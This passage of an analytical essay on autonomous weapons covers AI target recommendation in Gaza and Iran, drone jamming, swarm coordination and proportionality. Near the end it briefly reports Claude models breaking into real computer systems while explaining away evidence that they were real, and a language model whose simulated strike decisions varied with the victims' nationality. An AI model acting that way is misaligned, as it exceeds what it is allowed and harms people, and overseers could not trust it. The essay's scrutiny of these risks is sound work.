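Neither case justifies a general rule, such as trusting machines more because of the *Vincennes* or less because of the Patriots. Each is an example of one kind of failure and doesn't show how often crews were right to accept or reject their systems' output.

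### Target lists in Gaza

Israel has used at least two recommendation programs in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender. CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, says that such systems generated lists of up to 37,000 targets and that Israeli intelligence officials put Lavender's error rate at around 10 percent. It adds that military policy early in the war accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative the software identified. These figures come from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on unnamed intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

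The claim that reviews took 20 seconds is disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post report, think that the early accounts of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was choosing that level. On a list of 37,000 with an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 entries would be wrong. A reviewer ordered to treat the program's score as sufficient could spend an hour on each name and still approve most of those errors. Those approvals, and the number of civilian deaths the policy accepted, would be failures of policy more than of attention. Israel has not published data showing how large the lists were, how often they were wrong or how long officers usually took.

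### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States relied on recommendation software in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to suggest targets and help staff rank them. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon had used the system to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

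Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Much of the work saved was surely drudgery, but 20 people have fewer chances than 2,000 to notice that something is wrong.

The first day's strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). Other death tolls are higher. The school shared a block with buildings of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says the school was fenced off from the base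 sometime between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless passed the building to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, with a code marking it as a military target.

Journalists have given two accounts of the software's part in the Iran school strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said the compound would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades, and that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They said human reviewers would also have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

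In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, Maven used the outdated record and included the school among its recommended targets. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, adds that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes to the building, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

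The accounts agree that the error began with an old human record but conflict over whether software then passed it on. Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight on that point because they were familiar with the internal review, while many of Albergotti's were describing how target lists normally work. However, both sets of sources are largely anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October 2026. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Pentagon officials insist that Maven neither selects nor removes targets independently and that commanders decide. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter post openly hostile to the administration, Palantir told Bloomberg that it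 was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Erfan also cites a Bloomberg report that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If this is right, Minab involved an error of omission as well as one of commission, because people took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked. The Pentagon's and Palantir's statements could then both be true even if the approval provided little real control. A commander may have made the final decision and the software may have worked as designed, but the commander expected the software to catch outdated intelligence, and the software was designed on the assumption that people would.

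### Time, evidence and numbers

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of one person's attention within a day would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. One person working 24 hours without a break could give each target 86 seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair because lawyers and analysts may have examined many of the targets long before the war, but old reviews were part of the problem in Minab. A rule could reasonably require more review time for buildings than for a howitzer, which might move.

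Independent evidence matters more than extra review time. More time would not have saved the school in Minab if the reviewer had spent it rereading the same record. Suppose a program is wrong about 10 percent of its targets and a reviewer with separate evidence misses a fifth of those errors. Then 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong but still approved. If the reviewer instead consults the database that caused the program's errors, the share could stay close to 10 percent. Separate evidence was easy to find in Minab. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

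Reviewers should also write down what they see in a recent image before they see the software's label, because it is harder to judge the image independently afterwards. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World, which draws on Bloomberg, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more publicly available information and follow stricter procedures when refreshing planned targets. These changes are sensible, and software may be better than tired analysts at comparing thousands of old and new photographs. However, Maven still cannot correct the military's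 authoritative databases. Reviewers also have a new reason to relax when the software flags nothing, so somebody has to measure how many anomalies it misses.

Training probably helps people respond to visible mistakes, as the cadets' results suggest, but it cannot supply information that a reviewer lacks. Nor does it reduce the volume of targets. An army could limit the number of new targets per day to what its qualified reviewers can examine properly, and raise the limit by hiring more of them. Commanders will object that an enemy benefits from every delay. That objection is serious for missile launchers about to fire but weak for the thousandth building on a list. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Foreign Policy In Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) proposes a mandatory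 pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent further harm from the same bad data.

### What an overrule rate shows

Armies could also record how often reviewers reject the machine's recommendations. Critics tend to treat a low rate as proof of rubber-stamping, and defenders can treat it as proof that the software is good. It is consistent with both. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *r* the share of good recommendations they reject by mistake, then

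overrule rate = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that reviewers reject, then reviewers wrongly approve *e*(1 − *c*) of all recommendations. The three hypothetical targeting cells below each review 1,000 recommendations and reject 20, an overrule rate of 2 percent.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
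|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, alert reviewers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, lax reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Poor software, reviewers who reject at random or worse | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

A low rejection rate becomes informative once someone has measured the software's error rate separately. If 10 percent of a list is wrong and reviewers reject 1 percent of it, they have caught at most a tenth of the errors. Investigators also need to know at which stage the rejections were counted, because analysts may have removed most of the bad entries before the list reached the approving officer. A high rejection rate does not prove that the review was good either, and commanders who set a target for rejections would encourage officers to reject sound recommendations to meet it.

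Measuring *c* directly would be better. A second team could re-examine a random sample of approved targets, using fresh evidence without seeing the program's label. In exercises, trainers could plant errors on the list and count how many the reviewers find. To test for the failure in Minab, they could include a school under an old military label, give reviewers the usual number of targets and the usual deadline, and count how many ask for a new photograph.

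## Drone swarms and drones that attack without a radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone often loses the video feed because the enemy has jammed the radio link. The army must then either accept losing the drone or let its software finish the attack. Swarms also make human control difficult, because one person cannot steer a hundred drones even over a perfect link.

### How jamming cuts off the pilot

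A remotely piloted drone receives steering commands by radio and sends back video. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. The drone can follow the commands only if they are strong enough compared with the noise, and in open air a signal weakens with the square of the distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, the jammer is 1 kilometre from it, and both transmit at the same power. The noise then reaches the drone 10² = 100 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, it is about 10,000 times as strong. Radios that hop between frequencies help, but if the jammer is beside a likely target, the noise is strongest as the drone nears that target, when the pilot most needs the link. Even without a jammer, a hill or a row of houses can block the signal as the drone descends.

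Russia and Ukraine both use drones that unspool an optical fibre behind them. Jammers do not affect the fibre, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break. An army can therefore keep human control despite jamming if it accepts these drawbacks.

Onboard vision is the other remedy. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone that dozens of military units use. The pilot flew it by hand and selected a car moving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Its onboard computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and it can take over for the last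 500 metres. Jamming does little to stop the attack over that distance because the drone no longer depends on the radio link.

### What the software decides

In that test, a person chose the car, and the software then tracked it and steered the drone. In a jammed attack, the software also controls whether the attack continues. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a child runs into the road in the tenth second and the radio link is down, nobody can call off the attack, and the drone will swerve only if engineers have built it to react to bystanders.

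The software also needs a rule for what the drone does when it loses its target. If a targeted car disappears behind trees, the drone could abandon the attack, dive on the car's last position, or search for something that looks like the car. If it searches, it may hit a different car that no person chose. A setting that the pilot never sees may thus determine whether the drone can replace the pilot's target with one it selects itself. Reviewers should therefore ask what a drone does after it loses its target, as well as who selects the target at the start.

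Even the first choice can involve less human judgment than it appears to. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, Мартищенко quotes a Ukrainian soldier praising software that spots a target from a kilometre away and puts a square around it when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who accepts a square around something they can't see has no independent evidence that it is a tank, and is as exposed to automation bias as the officer with a long list.

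### Battlefield use in Ukraine and Russia

In most documented use, a person chooses the target and software guides the drone on its final approach. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that pilots still flew Ukraine's drones by hand until the last stretch, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. The technology is spreading quickly. According to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), more than 200 Ukrainian companies develop or make drones that use AI, the state's online marketplace for military units offers 46 such products, and the defence ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front. The products include modules for navigation and image stabilisation, so these figures do not show how many drones can choose a target.

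The evidence for independent target selection is much thinner. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test near Bakhmut. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) rightly presents the killings as the manufacturer's claim, because the company inferred the cause of death from bodies found afterwards and has a commercial interest in the story.

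A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 left better physical evidence. A small winged drone called a Molniya killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks. They concluded that soldiers had programmed the drones to fly to an approximate target, such as a petrol station, where software would recognise objects such as propane tanks and steer the drones into them without a pilot. The investigators could read the stored images and code because they were not encrypted. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) identifies the drone's computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a widely sold module.

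The investigators work for one side in the war, but the recovered hardware and code are stronger evidence than a company director's recollection. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) calls the drone fully autonomous, which is still open to argument. If Russian planners chose that petrol station and the software only picked which part of it to hit, the attack resembles a missile salvo at a particular line of tanks. If the drone would have dived on any propane tank it recognised in the district, it selected the target itself. According to Tu.no, the drone crashed into a wall on its way to the station and the debris killed the three civilians, so their deaths don't show that the software mistook people for something else.

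### How a swarm coordinates

The drones described so far fly alone. In a swarm, drones coordinate with one another without a person steering each of them. The basic method comes from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds published a simulation of flocking birds in which each bird followed three rules: keep a distance from neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to the middle of the group. A drone can apply the same rules by repeatedly adding a small correction to its velocity:

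correction = *a* · *s* + *b* · (*V* − *v*) + *c* · (*X* − *x*).

Here *s* points away from any drone that is too close, *v* and *x* are the drone's own velocity and position, and *V* and *X* are the averages for its neighbours. Engineers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*, and add another term that pulls the group towards its destination. The flock needs no leader, so if one drone is shot down, the rest can continue.

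The drones also share what their sensors detect. Each broadcasts to those nearby, which pass the message on until the whole group has it. These short links are harder to jam than long ones. If a neighbour is 100 metres away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 kilometre away, the neighbour's signal arrives 100 times as strong as the jammer's. A swarm may therefore stay coordinated after its commander has lost contact with it, which is useful to an army but a problem for anyone relying on being able to shut the swarm down remotely.

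Many designs divide up the work by bidding. A drone that detects a launcher announces it, each free drone replies with a bid, such as its flight time, and the lowest bidder takes the job. This needs little computing and still works when some drones are missing, but it can produce poor results. Suppose drone A is one minute from the first launcher and two from the second, while drone B is two minutes from the first and five from the second. If they bid on the first launcher first, A wins it and B has to take the second, for a total flight time of six minutes instead of the four it would take if they swapped jobs.

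Bidding determines which drone goes where. It also determines which targets the swarm attacks when there are more possible targets than drones and the software lowers each target's assigned value to account for what an attack would require, such as flight time. The swarm may then attack a truck instead of a tank because the truck is two minutes closer.

### When every drone follows its rules

A swarm can fail even when no drone malfunctions, because a rule that keeps two drones from colliding can bring a large group to a standstill. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied a harmless case in OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area. Each field exercise called for a larger swarm, but the launch area did not necessarily grow enough to give each vehicle more room. Satellite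 positioning errors added to the crowding. Vehicles blocked one another and could not get to their assignments.

Shared information can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose one drone photographs a tractor and its classifier gives a 0.6 probability, or odds of 1.5 to 1, that it is a howitzer. The drone sends this report to its neighbours, which repeat it. If the software starts from even odds and counts six copies of the report as six independent sightings, it calculates odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92. This exceeds the 0.9 threshold in the earlier howitzer example, though the swarm has only one poor photograph. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each report with its origin, but they have to anticipate the problem, and testing one drone at a time would not reveal it.

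Jamming can also split a swarm in two. Each half then holds its own auction, and both may send a drone to the same truck. The second drone might arrive several minutes later, when medics are treating the wounded. Tests therefore have to include lost messages and missing drones. They also have to cover different group sizes, because good behavior in a swarm of 20 is only limited evidence that a swarm of 200 will behave well.

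### How many drones one person can manage

Researchers at Brigham Young University developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can manage, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to attend to it before it can work alone again. Then

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and needs 10 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60/10 + 1 = 7 robots. While the first robot works, the operator can attend to six others for 10 seconds each before the first needs attention again. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the time the operator takes to remember what each robot was doing. If that adds 5 seconds to each interaction, fan-out falls to 60/15 + 1 = 5.

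Better autopilots lengthen the neglect time, so in principle one person can manage many more drones. Approving attacks is harder to speed up. If 100 drones each propose a target every ten minutes, a single operator has six seconds for each proposal, which is less than participants had to name a silhouette in the aircraft experiments. Proposals will also tend to come in bursts, because drones flying over the same column of vehicles all find targets at once. Giving each proposal one minute would take ten people working without a break. An army that insists on individual approval can still use a swarm, but it loses much of the saving in staff that made the swarm attractive.

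### Field trials with a hundred robots

OFFSET's results seem at first to refute the fan-out estimate. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied commanders who each supervised a mixed swarm of air and ground vehicles at military training sites. The final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that nobody could drive so many separately, so the commander chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made minor adjustments. The commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes, and also wore physiological sensors in the last exercise. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a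 time, and that they completed their missions.

A second team tested its own system at five urban training ranges over four years. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the team's last large experiment, in which one operator commanded more than 150 vehicles.

These results are impressive for moving robots around a town, but they are much less informative about choosing whom to attack. In the OFFSET interface described in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the robots recognised objects such as a medic, a civilian or a building by April Tags, printed patterns like large bar codes, which real civilians do not carry. Brief overload also matters more when weapons are involved. At six seconds per proposal, a commander who is overloaded for three minutes has 30 attacks to approve or reject in that time.

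So fan-out still applies, but to the number of decisions rather than the number of robots. Ordering 100 vehicles may take an operator no longer than ordering one, but making 100 separate judgements about targets still takes 100 times as long as making one.

### American, Chinese and Ukrainian programmes

The United States has organised its programmes around quantity. Replicator, announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but reportedly delivered hundreds. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. On 30 September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the headquarters would bring scattered drone efforts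 together under a four-star officer and should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

The command's stated mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange". These goals give an army a reason to use few people per drone, even though Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force. In November, Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was developing software to let one operator control a mixed group of air, land and sea systems. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its report describes an announcement, so it is not evidence that the software works.

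China has shown its swarms mainly in demonstrations. The state-owned company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it showed a truck that launches drones from 48 tubes. In 2022 researchers at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest. This flight is the most informative demonstration because the drones avoided obstacles on their own, using only onboard sensors and computers, without satellite navigation. In December 2025 another state company, AVIC, first flew the Jiutian, a large uncrewed aircraft designed to release smaller drones in flight. None of the demonstrations showed how a Chinese swarm would choose targets under jamming.

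Ukraine has used smaller groups in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. People set the target, and the drones coordinated with one another to determine when each would strike. These missions are a more useful guide to current warfare than a display of a hundred drones outside combat.

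### Control over the whole swarm

A commander who cannot approve every attack can instead control the swarm by setting its mission, area and permitted targets. The software then divides the work among the drones. *Scale-Invariant Specifications* shows how this can work for searching. The operator indicates which parts of a map matter, and each robot calculates its own route so that the group covers them. The instruction stays the same when robots join or drop out.

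Whether such orders amount to meaningful control depends heavily on how they describe the targets. Staff might order a swarm to destroy twelve rocket launchers they have just photographed in a wood, or they might give a broader order that allows it to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a valley during the next three hours. The verdicts below are inferences from the accounts of control discussed earlier.

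| Account | Twelve photographed launchers | Any armoured vehicle in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Control, if the information is current | No control; each new target needs an assessment |
| Roff and Moyes | Control | No control; the results are too hard to predict |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | Possible, if the commander knows enough about the valley |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if someone understands how the swarm can fail | Doubtful; the swarm must respond to civilians and surrender |
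| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Control, because people chose the targets | No control (level 5) |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Sufficient command | Sufficient command, if the limits are firm |

The accounts agree about the launchers because bidding over which drone hits which launcher doesn't change what the human chose. They disagree about the valley for the same reasons they disagree about the munition over a town, but the disagreement matters more with a swarm because one order can authorise a hundred attacks. If each attack had an independent 2 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing, the chance of at least one wrong attack would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

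However, the errors would be correlated because all hundred drones run the same software. Whatever makes one drone mistake a tractor for a tank will probably affect the others, whereas a hundred soldiers would rarely all make the same mistake. The average number of wrong attacks would still be two, but many missions might have none and a few might have dozens.

This is a good reason to apply limits to the swarm as a whole, including a cap on its total number of attacks. A commander could also release the drones in groups of ten and examine each group's results before releasing the next. This would replace a hundred hurried reviews with a few careful ones, and it could catch a shared error early. However, it requires a working link and slows the attack. If the link fails, the remaining drones should return or land, even if the army would prefer them to continue, because it could no longer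 control them.

### Whether armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, argued in 2020 that armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, because they could kill large numbers of people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that if nobody has to supervise each weapon, a small group can launch as many as it can buy.

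The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect". Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 small drones against people in a city, half of them reach someone, and half of those kill one person each. The attack kills 2,500 people. That is fewer than most estimates for the 1988 chemical attack on Halabja, which killed up to about 5,000, and far fewer than the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima. A much larger swarm could come closer to those death tolls, so it is reasonable to compare drone swarms with chemical weapons, though not with nuclear weapons.

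Paul Scharre has answered that governments can build defences, and that nets and other simple barriers stop small drones. Launching many drones together is also difficult, as crowding in OFFSET showed with only 250 vehicles planned. But attackers can spread their launches out. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled trucks into Russia and released 117 drones from them against air bases hundreds or thousands of kilometres from the front. The operation shows that surprise launches are possible, but because it used human pilots and struck parked aircraft, it does not show whether anyone could organise a massacre this way. Barriers would also protect an air base better than a crowded street.

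Kallenborn's premise about discrimination is weaker as a general claim. A swarm that attacks warships on the open sea may rarely endanger civilians, and twelve drones sent to attack twelve launchers are not a weapon of mass destruction just because they share a radio network. Size, target type and human approval matter more than whether the drones form a swarm. The term "weapon of mass destruction" best fits a very large swarm that searches for people and attacks without anyone approving the targets.

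Russell's point about numbers still holds despite these objections. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered hundreds of thousands of people, but their leaders needed many participants, some of whom could have refused. Software that attacks people on sight would remove most of the need for participants. This is a reason to strictly limit stockpiles of small antipersonnel drones that can select their own targets, whether or not diplomats agree to call them weapons of mass destruction.

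## Whether autonomous weapons would make war more or less harmful

Replacing soldiers with software removes people who might refuse to take part in a massacre. It also removes people who might commit one, or who might panic at a checkpoint and shoot a family in a car. The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons has three premises:

1. Soldiers kill civilians by mistake and commit crimes, often out of fear, anger or exhaustion.
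2. Autonomous weapons could kill fewer people wrongly.
3. Anyone who can reduce wrongful killing at an acceptable cost should do so.

If all three are true, armies should develop these weapons and use them once they are good enough. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, published by the roboticist Ronald Arkin in 2010, gave the best-known version of this argument. Governments have made similar claims, including the United States in a 2018 paper to the GGE on the weapons' humanitarian benefits. In September 2026 Russia told a United Nations meeting, without citing data, that it already saw big advantages in the weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law and no convincing reason for new limits.

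### What soldiers do wrong

Arkin relies on a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a noncombatant or damaged Iraqi property. Seventeen percent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Angry troops were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat civilians.

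This is good evidence that stress makes soldiers behave worse, but weaker evidence about wrongful killing, because the survey mostly counted kicks and broken property. It also covered troops who met civilians face to face, whereas a loitering munition would mostly replace missiles and piloted drones, whose crews do not have that contact.

Many wrongful deaths have nothing to do with a soldier's emotions. The school in Minab was on a target list because of an old record. Arkin's own list of reasons people kill civilians in war includes ethnic cleansing, punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. He answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but the leaders who would give the weapons their orders can think this way. A robot without anger would still obey an order to clear a village, unless engineers had built in a refusal that those leaders could not remove.

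Some soldiers refuse to shoot, or miss on purpose. Arkin cites a claim from the Second World War that only 15 percent of 400 American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions. Historians doubt the figure, but if it is partly right, reluctance to kill has spared many people. Autonomy could therefore reduce crimes that begin in the ranks while making crimes ordered from above easier to carry out.

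### Whether machines would make fewer mistakes

Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers, to combine more information before firing, and to feel no fear or anger. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done. A robot in a squad could also report crimes by the soldiers, which might deter them from committing any. Above all, a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while the target is uncertain.

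Robots could save many lives at checkpoints by holding fire longer than soldiers can. A soldier may have two seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb, while a robot could let the car come close and lose only hardware. The philosopher Erich Riesen, in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), adds that armies could demand more certainty before such a machine fires, or have it use non-lethal force. He mentions John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would destroy weapons instead of the people holding them.

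The advantage shrinks if the robot is guarding a platoon, because waiting then puts soldiers at risk. It also depends on what the army wants, since a commander who can set the software to require 99 percent certainty can also set it to accept 60 percent. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "Maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025. A government with that priority may use better sensors to attack more targets rather than to attack more carefully.

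Systems without emotions can still make errors. A classifier, for example, can mistake a tractor for a howitzer. Something like scenario fulfilment can also occur in software. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real.

In 2010 Arkin still listed telling combatants from noncombatants, and turning the law of war into something a machine could apply, among the "daunting problems remaining". In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) disputes the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. He is right to doubt that claim, since a weapon doesn't need compassion to tell a warship from a fishing boat, but this doesn't show that any existing weapon can tell a fighter from a civilian in a town.

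No published field study appears to compare wrongful deaths from autonomous weapons with those from soldiers attacking similar targets in similar places. Ship defences have operated for decades, but mostly where there are few civilians. The attacks reported from Ukraine are too few and too poorly documented to yield an error rate. Armies could collect better evidence by running the software silently alongside human crews, recording what it would have attacked, and having investigators check both sets of choices afterwards. This would put nobody at additional risk, though investigators could not always find out who had been in a building.

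### A soldier with the same software

Even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than an unaided soldier, that would not settle whether to remove the soldier, because a soldier using the weapon's software might make fewer still. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with possible targets, a soldier working alone would wrongly attack 50 and an autonomous weapon 20. If the soldier had the weapon's sensors and software, and the army attacked only targets that both accepted, a soldier who caught half of the software's mistakes would reduce the wrong attacks to 10. A soldier who approved everything the software selected would leave the number at 20 and only delay the attacks.

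Advocates of full autonomy therefore have to show either that human approval adds too little to justify the time it takes, or that jamming makes it impossible. Arkin's comparison of autonomous weapons with human soldiers shows neither. Riesen compares them with drones that people operate, which is closer to the choice armies face, but he asks only that autonomous weapons match the average performance of those drones. Better software should also improve piloted drones, which would raise the standard that autonomous weapons have to meet.

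A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan shows what a person can and cannot add to a decision to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost in August 2009. They were twenty hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

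Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would accept autonomous weapons at sea or high in the air, but not in close combat on the ground, because "AI computes; it does not judge."

His story only partly supports that conclusion. A human made the judgment, with experienced soldiers around him, and got it wrong under the exhaustion and danger that Arkin describes. A machine given the same reports might also have fired, since the reports all agreed. Ramos needed information that contradicted them, such as a reliable position for every Ranger nearby, and either a person or a program could have acted on it.

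A person can also doubt reports that agree, for example by asking whether the snipers and the gunners saw the same movement, in which case their reports don't independently confirm each other. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did something similar in 1983, when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five, and the satellite's software did not include that knowledge of war. Human judgement is most useful when the person has such knowledge and a little time to use it. Ramos had been fighting for twenty hours, which probably made it harder for him to judge well.

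### Whether proportionality can be computed

Proportionality is harder to automate than recognition because it compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Software can estimate the civilian harm. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that four people are in the house beside a howitzer, and the blast would have a 50 percent chance of killing each of them if they were there. The expected harm is 0.3 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.6 deaths. No similar calculation gives the value of destroying the howitzer, because that depends on the commander's plans. It may be much higher an hour before an assault than an hour before a ceasefire.

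A commander can decide beforehand how much civilian harm to accept for a given target, for instance by allowing attacks on howitzers only when the expected harm is below 0.1 deaths. Riesen rightly says in the Blog of the APA post that whether machines can reliably apply judgements people have already made is an empirical question. The calculation is trivial for a warship on an empty sea, but in a town the value of a target can change after launch, and the weapon will go on using the old value. A low fixed limit on civilian harm avoids this problem, so it is safer than a ratio of harm to target value. Israel's reported limit on civilian deaths per junior Hamas operative would be very easy to program, but that would not make it lawful.

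Having a language model weigh each case afresh creates a different problem, because its decisions may depend on the civilians' nationality. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, in 13 when they were French, and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test was informal, but the difference between 0 and 27 strikes in 32 runs is far too large to be chance. An army that tested Sonnet only with invented countries, where it struck 21 times, would have missed this.

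### Who may be put at risk

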